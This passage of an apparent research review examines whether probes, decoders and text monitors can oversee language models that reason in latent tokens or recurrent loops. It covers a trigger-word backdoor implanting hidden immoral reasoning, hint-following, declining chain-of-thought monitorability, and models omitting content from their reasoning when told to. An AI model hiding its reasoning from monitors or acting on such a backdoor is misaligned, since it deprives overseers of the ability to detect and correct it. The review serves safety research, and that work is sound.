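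To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the written argument in each hint-driven case with one from a random question. The fine-tuned reader's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which confirms that the reader can use a mismatch when there is one. But this version of the task is easy, because an argument about a different question stands out more than a weak argument about the right one.

The decoded latent tokens were useful for arithmetic but not for the common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's decoder, which learned during training to write out the step behind each latent token, produced the same sentence, "People tend to go to a vacation in a house", for a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve and one about finding a snake on a mountain. The logit lens mostly decoded CODI's latent tokens into words such as "typically" and "especially", and SIM-CoT's into fragments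 such as "h" and "b".

SIM-CoT's decoder can produce misleading text even in arithmetic. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 to District A and 209 to District C, and the model has to find how many go to District B. The model answered 193, which was both the correct answer and the hint. The decoded steps included "1980 − 198 = 1710" and "216/3 = 72", which are irrelevant to the problem, and the first is also wrong. An overseer couldn't tell from these steps whether the model had copied the hint or the decoder had failed to translate the model's reasoning. Adding the decoder's text raised the arithmetic reader's score only from 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the logit lens.

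### Results on unfamiliar questions

Ferreira and colleagues then applied the same monitors, without retraining them, to SVAMP, which contains more arithmetic word problems, and to SIQA, which asks about social situations. The figures in brackets are the changes from the familiar questions.

| Version | SVAMP: reader | SVAMP: probe | SIQA: exact match | SIQA: reader | SIQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
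| No-CoT | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.60 | 0.67 (−0.04) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written | 0.89 (−0.03) | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.56 | 0.64 (−0.04) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.81 (0.00) | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.60 | 0.64 (−0.14) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 (−0.03) | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.63 | 0.62 (−0.17) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

The researchers conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in text or in latent tokens. The arithmetic results support this. All four probes scored between 0.90 and 0.91 on familiar problems, and their scores fell by no more than 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

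The results on the social questions fit the conclusion much less well. The probes' scores fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for the two latent versions, compared with 0.05 for the version that wrote its reasoning. SIM-CoT's probe ended at 0.53, barely better than guessing and worse than checking whether the answer matched the hint, so access to the internals made monitoring worse in that case. The version of the model mattered more than anything else in the comparison, with probe scores ranging from 0.53 to 0.88 on the same task with the same kind of access.

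But the missing text alone can't explain this range. The no-CoT version doesn't write any reasoning either, yet its probe lost only 0.06 and scored highest. Reading hidden states also can't account for all of the latent probes' losses, because the readers given only questions and answers lost 0.14 and 0.17 on the same two versions. The conditions under which the latent versions follow hints seem to have changed between the two sets of questions. Ferreira and colleagues don't identify the cause, and two training methods on one small model are too few to show whether latent reasoning in general has this effect.

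On unfamiliar questions, CODI's probe still scored about as well as the written version's, at 0.74 against 0.76, and it lost more because it started higher. Reviewers could mistake CODI's lead on familiar questions, 0.91 against 0.81, for a safety margin, but the lead disappears when the questions change. They would have even less reason to expect SIM-CoT's fall from 0.78 to 0.53. Reviewers should test every probe on kinds of questions its builders didn't use, and should include a no-CoT model to find out whether the loss comes from latent reasoning or merely from the absence of text.

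Probes can also be used on models that write out their reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* found that a linear probe on the hidden states of written reasoning predicted unsafe final answers significantly better than any of the text-based methods tested. A fair comparison for a latent model with a probe is therefore often a model that writes out its reasoning and has both a probe and a monitor that reads the text. Ferreira and colleagues tested probes and text monitors separately, so their results don't show how much combining them would help.

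### Bad reasoning behind acceptable answers

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) studies a more serious fault than following a hint. It tests whether a probe can detect a latent model that reasons about deceiving or harming people but then gives an acceptable answer. Ramjee trained the model, a GPT-2 version of Coconut with 124 million parameters, to reason this way.

The training data came from 12,000 short social scenarios. In one, Jack has never repaid the $10,000 a friend lent him to start a business. The good action is to give the friend $12,000, and the bad one is to say he gave the money to charity as repayment. GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning for each scenario. Coconut's staged training then replaced these steps with latent tokens.

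Two invented words at the start of the prompt controlled which version the model learned. An arming word accompanied immoral reasoning, and a release word allowed the model to act on that reasoning.

| Words in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Action in the training data | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
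| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the arming word, the model behaves almost exactly like the normal model, but adding the release word makes it behave badly. Ramjee calls this state "armed". Researchers can use this definition to label the hidden state without interpreting the latent tokens.

Ramjee trained a separate linear probe for each of six latent tokens to distinguish prompts with both words from prompts with only the release word. The model acts differently on these two kinds of prompt. Ramjee then tested the probes on prompts with only the arming word and prompts with neither word, where the model's actions are nearly always moral.

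| Latent token | Accuracy on the training comparison | Accuracy on the new comparison | AUROC on the new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the last probe is only slightly better than chance on the new comparison. Ramjee interprets the decline as planning followed by suppression, in which the model considers the bad action early and moves towards the good one as it nears its answer. On this view, a monitor should concentrate on the first latent tokens.

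A simpler explanation is that the probe detects traces of the arming word, which appears only in the prompts of the positive cases in both comparisons. Such a probe would succeed without detecting any bad reasoning. Ramjee's design rules out a probe that merely recognises the release word, but not one that recognises the arming word.

The result for the first latent token strengthens this objection. In Coconut, this token is the model's hidden state at the marker that opens the latent phase. At that point the model has read the prompt but has not yet fed any hidden state back into itself, so the probe works best before any latent reasoning has taken place. The fall to 58.3% is what we would expect if a trace of the arming word gradually faded.

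The bad actions don't prove bad latent reasoning, either. A model could learn a rule such as "choose the bad action if both words are present" and apply it directly to the prompt when answering. To test this, a researcher could swap the latent tokens between runs with both words and runs with only the release word, leaving the prompts unchanged. If the actions followed the latent tokens, the decision would be encoded in those tokens.

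A better test of the probe would add a third invented word that appears equally often with moral and immoral reasoning, to show how much the probe reacts to any unfamiliar word. An even better test would induce the bad reasoning through many ordinary situations that have no single word in common. Ramjee acknowledges that implanted reasoning may differ from misbehaviour that develops by itself, and that larger models may behave differently.

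### What a successful probe proves

Both studies show why a good AUROC needs careful interpretation. An overseer may want to make four claims about a behaviour, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The information is present in the hidden states | Any method that recovers it on new examples |
| A labelled probe can find it | A probe that beats monitors without access to the hidden states, including on new kinds of question |
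| The model uses it | An intervention on it that changes the answer more than a random change of similar size |
| It came from the reasoning, not the prompt | A signal that appears during the reasoning, or that differs when the prompts are the same |

The weakest claim a probe can support is that information is present in a model's hidden states, because those states depend on everything in the prompt and are bound to contain traces of it. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews earlier work on probes and points out that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that could be computed from the input. It also warns that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the result covers only one kind of probe at one place in the model. SIM-CoT's 0.53 on social questions, for instance, doesn't show that its hidden states had lost the information, since a new probe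 trained on those questions might find it.

To show that a probe has found something in the hidden states, its builder has to rule out easier explanations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a useful standard:

gain from hidden states = probe's score − score of the best baseline

One baseline always chooses the more common label, and the other is a classifier that reads only the prompt's text. We can also compare Ferreira and colleagues' AUROC scores with a baseline, their question-and-answer reader. On familiar arithmetic, the hidden states add 0.09 over that reader for both CODI and SIM-CoT. On familiar common-sense questions, they add 0.13 for CODI and nothing for SIM-CoT, whose probe scores 0.01 below the reader. These gains are much smaller than one would expect from the headline scores of 0.78 to 0.91.

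A probe can also memorise its examples. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training a second probe of the same kind on labels assigned to words at random. If the first probe gets 95% right on the real labels and the second gets 90% right on the random ones, most of the first score may reflect the probe's capacity to learn rather than what the hidden states represent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, reports that linear probes usually do better on this test than more complex ones.

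Researchers can inflate a probe's score by choosing the best layer after looking at the test results. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only training data. Ferreira and colleagues' probe learns how much weight to give each layer, which also avoids the problem as long as the test examples are not used in training.

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studied three models with four to eight billion parameters that write out their reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and a probe was trained to identify the hinted option from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the probe was right at least 86% of the time, and its accuracy stayed high even when the final answer didn't follow the hint.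 In those cases, an overseer who took the probe's success as proof that the hint had influenced the answer would have wrongly accused the model.

Researchers have to intervene to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Li and colleagues did this with the 14-billion-parameter model from their security study. Their probe had learned a direction in the hidden states associated with identifying a vulnerability. While the model worked, they replaced each hidden state's component along this direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for five random directions. The difference suggests that the model uses this direction, but it is small and, with so few cases, could plausibly be chance. Neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Ramjee reports a similar intervention on what their probes detected.

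Where a probe reads also matters, because the influence can bypass the latent tokens. On the logic puzzles, patching those tokens had no effect, but Aswal and colleagues recovered a GPT-2 model's original answer by restoring the hidden states at the prompt's positions.

### Separating the reasoning from the prompt

The origin of the signal matters because overseers learned things from the written reasoning that were not in the prompt. If a probe only detects a tempting hint in the prompt, overseers could have found the hint by reading the prompt.

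One check is to probe the model before and after it reasons. *Why2Speak* did this with models that write their reasoning before deciding whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, the probes predicted the decision only modestly better than a classifier that read the prompt. Afterwards they did substantially better, so the reasoning had added information about the decision. In Ramjee's results, by contrast, the signal was strongest at the start.

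In a task much like Ferreira and colleagues', Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes could predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. They suggested each answer option in turn, so the same hard question could be labelled as influenced by one hint and as agreeing with another, and its difficulty alone couldn't determine the label. In a narrower test, which left out the cases where the model resisted the hint, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, after it had read the full reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

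The comparison favours the probes because Mirtaheri and Belkin removed every case in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and those are the cases where a reader has the best chance of detecting its influence. The results still show that a probe on a latent model could succeed because the model was already inclined to follow the hint when it finished reading the question. Such a probe could be useful, and could even be used to stop the model before it answered, but it wouldn't have recovered any reasoning.

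The hint can also become hard to detect partway through the reasoning and easy to detect again later. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, a probe could identify the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the written reasoning. Its accuracy fell in the middle almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. If latent reasoning had a similar pattern, a probe on one latent token could miss an influence that was easy to detect a few tokens earlier or later.

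Ferreira and colleagues made a partial check by training some probes only on the hidden states of the reasoning. On arithmetic problems, these probes could detect hint-following from CODI's and SIM-CoT's latent tokens, and they mostly did better than a reader of the decoded words. The signal was generally weaker for common-sense questions. These results show that some of the information reaches the latent tokens, but it may not have arisen there, because the model has already processed the hint by the time it produces them.

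A stricter test keeps everything the same except the thing the probe is supposed to detect. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of options a language model had considered but not chosen. In an exploratory version of the experiment, a probe could find the right unchosen option by elimination once it had identified the chosen one. Sion then compared pairs of problems in which the choice and the candidates' own hidden states were identical, but the correct unchosen option differed. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sion concludes only that this probe had not found the alternatives, not that the model never represented them.

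### Naming the behaviour in advance

A probe starts with random or zero weights and can detect hint-following only after someone trains it on hidden states labelled by whether the hint changed the answer. To create those labels, Ferreira and colleagues had to decide what counted as following a hint, build prompts that could cause it, train models to do it and run every problem twice. Ramjee had to implant the bad reasoning. In both cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for before they trained the probe.

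*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that a few examples of a behaviour may be enough to train a reliable probe for it. This would help a developer who had seen a rare fault a few times and wanted to catch it again. It wouldn't help with a fault that nobody has seen, because there would be no positive examples.

The shared message board in the Hugging Face incident was a surprise of this kind. A developer could train a probe for such behaviour only after discovering it some other way.

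A collection of probes could detect more kinds of behaviour, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each of 50 probes wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs, and their errors were independent, about 39% of ordinary runs would be flagged by at least one probe (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To reduce these false alarms, developers would have to set stricter thresholds, and each probe would then miss more of the behaviour it was built to detect. Training pressure can also weaken probes, because a model may learn to change its hidden states in ways that a probe no longer detects.

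Activation oracles answer questions about hidden states in words, so they don't need a separate set of labels for each behaviour. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model went back on an earlier step, and says they should be particularly valuable for latent reasoning. It also says that clear limitations remain. Someone still has to ask the right question, although asking "What is the model doing here?" requires less foresight than labelling a set of examples. An oracle might also reveal an unexpected fault, and a developer could then label examples of it and train a probe to detect it.

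## Whether the small-model results hold for large deployed models

The evidence on latent tokens comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly from models with one billion or fewer. The most capable deployed models are almost certainly much larger, although their developers do not publish their sizes. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any of these models distils written reasoning into latent tokens, so nobody can check directly whether the small-model results hold at that scale. Researchers have instead measured a related change in large models, which can now do more before they need to write anything.

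### Three routes to less visible reasoning

Walt's problem has the intermediate results 24 and 28. A CODI model stores them in latent tokens, because its developers trained it to replace the written solution with vectors. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, so it could compute 24 on one loop and 28 on a later one. A capable ordinary model may get from the question to 13 in a single pass. All three print only 13. Developers choose to use latent tokens or recurrent depth, but the ability to skip written steps can also grow as models improve generally.

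Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, is the best-known open model with recurrent depth. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) gave it two layers that process the input, a block of four layers that can run any number of times, and two layers that produce the output. With r loops, each token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. The method needs no special training data, so the loops are not trained to reproduce worked solutions. Geiping and colleagues argue that it can also capture reasoning that is hard to put into words.

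Counting layers gives a rough comparison of how much serial computation each design allows before any text appears.

| Model | Layers in a row without text |
|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion, writing its steps | 16 |
| The same model with CODI and six latent tokens | 7 × 16 = 112 |
| Huginn, 3.5 billion, 32 loops | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 |

Researchers call this quantity opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a definition of it and recommends tracking it for AI systems. Under this definition, written tokens interrupt the hidden computation because training on ordinary text ties their meaning to natural language. The count continues through latent tokens because their meaning isn't tied to natural language in this way.

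The number of layers limits how long a hidden chain of steps can be, but not how much the model can do within that limit. Better training could let a model with the same number of layers solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Harder problems with nothing written down

In December 2026, UK AISI published measurements of this ability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its researchers looked for the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working. They expressed difficulty as the estimated time a strong competition student would need, not the time the model spent computing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

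The figure is uncertain. When AISI tested Astra before its release in September, it warned that its estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It says that existing tasks are too short for a reliable measurement. But even 8 minutes would be more than AISI found for any earlier model, so the figure has fairly clearly risen, although the two estimates may not use the same problems.

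Mathematics problems also have answers that a program can check. A 40-minute result on competition problems doesn't mean that Astra could plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage without writing. The result still weakens the assumption that a model must write whenever a problem would take a person several steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on these tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

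In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI used two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a CoT, and how well it can control what it writes in its CoT when told to. Models performed better without a CoT when the base model had lower perplexity and when some changes were made to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could make the CoT easier for the model to control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their CoTs.

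Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Its logarithm is the average loss per token in ordinary language training. It plausibly matters here because text often contains a result without the working, such as the total at the bottom of a bill. To predict that total, the model has to compute it before the next token, so a model that predicts such text better has probably learned to do more in one pass.

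If perplexity is the main cause, the problem may be growing quickly. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17% a year.

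draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that perplexity and performance without a CoT are strongly correlated, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across successive models can't isolate the cause, though, because newer models also differ in size, data, architecture and later training. It would be more convincing if several models with the same perplexity but different architectures did equally well without writing.

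The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their CoT rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more training after the base-model stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, so a reviewer should not assume that more reinforcement learning makes a CoT safer or less safe to rely on. AISI found that recent models, when explicitly instructed to leave specified content out of their reasoning, did so better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use.

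### What this changes for distilled models

None of these results concerns latent tokens, but they affect how far the experiments on small models generalise. Suppose a model scores 40% when it answers immediately, 90% with written reasoning and 85% with latent tokens. The latent version keeps 45 of the 50 points gained from written reasoning, or 90%. If a stronger base model scores 80% when it answers immediately and the other two scores stay the same, the latent version keeps only 5 of 10 points, or 50%. The latent version is equally accurate in both cases, so the share of the gain it keeps becomes less informative as the score for immediate answers rises. A reviewer of a large model would need harder problems, on which written reasoning still helps a lot.

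A strong model also needs its latent tokens less. When Aswal and colleagues removed these tokens from Coconut and CODI models with one billion parameters or fewer, the models solved logic puzzles just as well. If a much larger model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics in its ordinary layers, it could bypass its latent tokens on many more tasks. Even a perfect translation of those tokens would then reveal little about how it reached its answers. Small models have to do more of their arithmetic in the tokens that researchers can read, so they may make latent reasoning look easier to oversee than it would be in large models.

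Harder tasks could partly offset this. Developers will use stronger models for longer work, and if a model writes no text, its reasoning on a long enough task still has to pass through the latent tokens. But the solutions researchers have read from latent tokens are mostly two to five steps long, which is weak evidence that they could read longer ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, which extended the debate over hidden reasoning to a deployed model. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the method applies to part of the model and saves computing power. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible.

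Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. They were concerned that Astra might do much of its thinking in "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning that people can't read.

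Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this is reassuring because GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one step, which is why later models had to write down their reasoning. If each of Astra's steps is at most twice as deep, Astra should still need to write out its reasoning on long problems. Six latent tokens multiply the hidden depth of a CODI model by seven, so Astra's use of recurrence changes depth much less than the distillation methods do.

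Pachocki's figure gives an upper limit on the length of Astra's hidden reasoning, but it does not show how much Astra can do within that length. AISI's estimates suggest that it can do far more than earlier models. Some looped designs save memory by letting all the loops share one key-value cache. The first loop at a new token could then use what the last loop computed at an earlier token, and hidden depth would grow as the text got longer. Pachocki's figure rules out this growth only if it counts reasoning that passes through the shared cache.

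OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, reports tests of monitors that saw only the CoT, only the actions, or both. The tests measured recall, the share of bad behaviour that each monitor caught. Astra's CoT contained less incriminating information than the CoTs of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also much better at following instructions about its reasoning. For CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra reached 60.9%.

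The loss was far from total. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra mathematics task to solve while it worked on something else. A monitor that checked the CoT and actions for unrelated mathematics always detected the extra task. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that any reasoning it needs to write down should remain visible. This fits the limited depth that Pachocki described. However, the monitor was looking for a known kind of task, and mathematics is unusually easy to recognise.

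People outside OpenAI had less evidence. AISI did not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent. The Stack reports that when AISI evaluated Astra on long simulated cyberattacks through the interface available to customers, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The Stack also quotes an independent review that found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". An outside investigator who depends on summaries can lose access to the reasoning even if the model still writes it.

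The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the less researchers can conclude from finding no sign of bad intentions in its chain of thought. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the limits of monitoring.

### Capability or architecture

OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to Astra's greater capability. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI and was first author of the 2025 warning about CoT monitoring, said the cause was a jump in intelligence, not changes in architecture or direct pressure on the CoT. Pachocki, who co-wrote the warning, also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

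Some evidence supports this view. Given the link between perplexity and performance without a chain of thought, monitorability should decline even in ordinary transformers. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the decline is not confined to OpenAI. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeating layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, as does making the model larger.

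Capability and architecture are hard to separate. Developers use recurrent depth because it improves performance for a given model size. If it also lowers perplexity, an analysis that attributes the change to lower perplexity will count part of the architecture's effect as capability. OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes improve performance without a chain of thought. Critics also argue that the jump from earlier models is larger than the previous trend would predict, which suggests an additional cause.

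OpenAI could test its explanation by training two models on the same data and compute, one with recurrence and one without, and comparing how hard they are to monitor at equal general ability. If both were equally hard to monitor, OpenAI's explanation would be much more plausible. The cause matters because developers could avoid a particular architecture but could hardly avoid making models more capable. If capability is the main cause, a ban on recurrent depth would preserve less monitorability than its supporters hope.

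Astra's recurrent architecture could still be worth avoiding. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the method and add more loops until the reasoning was completely opaque. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes a middle position, describing recurrence as a step towards opaque reasoning and raising the question of how big the step is. That question would be easier to answer if developers disclosed the opaque serial depth of each new model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the 2025 paper included a request for developers to report changes of this kind. Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture, but the first public account came from an anonymous source.

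### Trying to read a looped model

If loops hide some of a model's reasoning, an overseer might still be able to decode it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues tried this with Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. They gave it arithmetic problems and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked among the decoded words from loop to loop. In the team problem from earlier, a model that worked step by step should favour 8 first, then 16, then 24.

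Lu and colleagues used two methods to decode the hidden states. The logit lens compares a state directly with the vocabulary. The coda lens first sends the state through Huginn's two output layers, which normally prepare it for that comparison. They found only limited evidence of readable intermediate steps, and whether a computation looked meaningful depended heavily on which layer of the repeated block they examined and which lens they used.

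More loops also brought only small gains in accuracy, and Huginn stayed well behind models that write out their steps. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the lenses missed steps that Huginn carried out or Huginn did little step-by-step reasoning.

CODI's and Coconut's vectors often decode to intermediate results from the kind of written solutions they were trained on, while Huginn had no such solutions to compress. This supports Dilgren and Wiegreffe's suspicion that these results are readable more because of the training data than because of latent reasoning in general. If they are right, success in decoding a distilled model is weak evidence that a looped one can be decoded. LOTUS, the looped method that kept most of the gain from written reasoning at three billion parameters, trains its loops to predict written steps, so it may be easier to read than Huginn.

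### Could latent reasoning be easier to oversee?

Some people argue that latent reasoning could eventually help overseers. Written chains of thought may become unreadable as developers train models harder, and a model that drifts away from plain English would spread each thought over many strange tokens that all affect one another. A latent reasoner is supposed to compress a whole thought into one vector. With a good enough decoder, an overseer could translate that vector separately and perhaps learn more than they would have from the text.

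The first part of this argument is stronger than it was a year ago, since AISI and OpenAI both expect chains of thought to become less useful. But when a model writes out its reasoning, an overseer can examine its hidden states as well as the text. Latent reasoning would improve oversight only if it made hidden states easier to read by enough to outweigh the loss of the text.

The claim that each vector holds a whole thought has little support so far. In Carmen's crossword problem, Coconut stored the inputs to a multiplication at one position and the result at the next. In Liang and Pan's tests of CODI, several latent tokens held the same intermediate value, and changing some of them made almost no difference. Even in SIM-CoT, which trains each latent token to encode a separate step, tokens decoded to irrelevant or false steps on some problems. Latent tokens also influence one another, as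 written tokens do, so an accurate translation of one may not explain what it contributes to the answer.

A model uses the same weights for its written reasoning and its final answers, so training it to give acceptable answers may also teach it to write acceptable-looking reasoning. The way developers train Coconut and CODI suggests that latent tokens are more exposed to this pressure, although looking very different from ordinary output might give them some protection. The loss on the answer is backpropagated through every latent token, so training directly adjusts the reasoning to produce the desired output. With written reasoning, a developer can at least avoid scoring the text, although reinforcement learning will still favour whatever reasoning leads to rewarded answers.

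In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, Coconut's solutions were much harder to verify on a one-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2. This is only weak evidence against the claim that latent tokens naturally become clearer with scale, because the larger Coconut model barely used its tokens for arithmetic and both models are tiny compared with Astra. Larger models should be the best test of the claim, because they have longer vectors and more capacity to encode a complete thought in each one. Establishing it would require training a much larger latent reasoner that depends on its tokens, then showing that a decoder can recover reasons as well as numbers.

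## Choosing a faster model that can still be overseen

A developer can make a model faster without replacing the whole written solution with latent tokens. The alternatives differ in how much they leave for an overseer to read.

| Way to save time | What an overseer can still read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | The same text as before | A second, smaller model to train and run |
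| A smaller model that writes more | More text | Some capability, and possibly the time saved |
| A mixture of written and latent steps | The steps chosen for writing | The remaining steps |
| Latent tokens reserved for reports | Reports on behaviours chosen in advance | The rest of the reasoning |
| Shortened text, then repaired | Short text with more of the reasoning restored | Part of the time saved |

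### Writing the same text faster

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a small one to predict what the large model will write next. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* applies this to the written explanations of Alpamayo-R1, a ten-billion-parameter driving model.

In each round, the small draft model generates a block of up to 16 tokens. The large model processes the whole block in one pass and predicts its own token at every position. Software keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, inserts the large model's token there and discards the rest. For example, if the draft is "slow down for the cyclist ahead" but the large model would have written "slow down for the pedestrian ahead", the software keeps "slow down for the" and adds "pedestrian". If each word is one token, the large model has produced five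 tokens in one pass instead of five passes.

Checking is faster than writing because the large model can process all the words in the draft together, as it does with a prompt. When writing, it needs the fourth word before it can produce the fifth. Its choices after "cyclist" are useless because they follow a word it would not have written.

If the large model always picks its most probable token, the finished explanation is the one it would have written alone. A monitor therefore loses nothing, and a poor draft model costs only time. The speed-up is approximately:

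S = L / (1 + c)

L is the average number of tokens gained per round, and c is the time spent drafting divided by the time for one pass of the large model. In the best case on one test set, L was 7.4 and c was about 0.7, for a speed-up of about 4.4. This would raise the writing speed from 34 to 148 tokens per second on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A typical 17-token explanation would take about 0.12 seconds instead of 0.51.

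The fourfold figure is calculated from these quantities, not measured on a whole system running in a car. Even 0.12 seconds would use up nearly all of SlackDrive's strictest budget of 0.13 seconds. The method also hasn't been tested on explanations hundreds of tokens long. For a developer who can accept the remaining delay, it is still the obvious first thing to try, because it doesn't change what the overseer reads.

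### Using a smaller model that writes more

A smaller model takes less time per token, so it can write more in the same time. OpenAI studied how this affects monitorability by training a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then giving each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability, with capability measured by average pass rates on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces programming problems.

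In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, and nearly as capable. OpenAI calls the extra computation and lost capability from using the smaller model the "monitorability tax", and describes the lost capability as small. The result comes from one training run per model, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be higher on unfamiliar work.

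OpenAI did not consider waiting time in this comparison, so replacing a large model with a smaller one that writes more tokens may not give faster answers. Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per token and writes 500 tokens, which takes 10 seconds. A smaller model that takes 5 milliseconds per token can write up to 2,000 tokens before it becomes slower. The developer has to measure whether the smaller model needs more than that to reach a similar answer.

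Another option is to keep the first answer quick and ask for more reasoning only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their original reasoning and answer were still in context. Monitors that read the follow-up reasoning did better, especially when the original reasoning was short. Monitors that saw only the follow-up answer improved less. Asking afterward can't prevent an action the model has already taken. It is also less promising for latent models, whose written explanations may not match their latent reasoning.

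### Writing some steps and not others

The value of a hybrid model to an overseer depends on how the developer chooses the part it writes.

Zhou and colleagues' models write out about a fifth of the tokens in each step. The researchers choose those tokens with LLMLingua-2, a model trained on GPT-4's judgements of which words in a text are important. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.4% accuracy on four arithmetic tests, compared with 64.1% when they chose the written tokens at random and 62.1% when they chose the least important ones.

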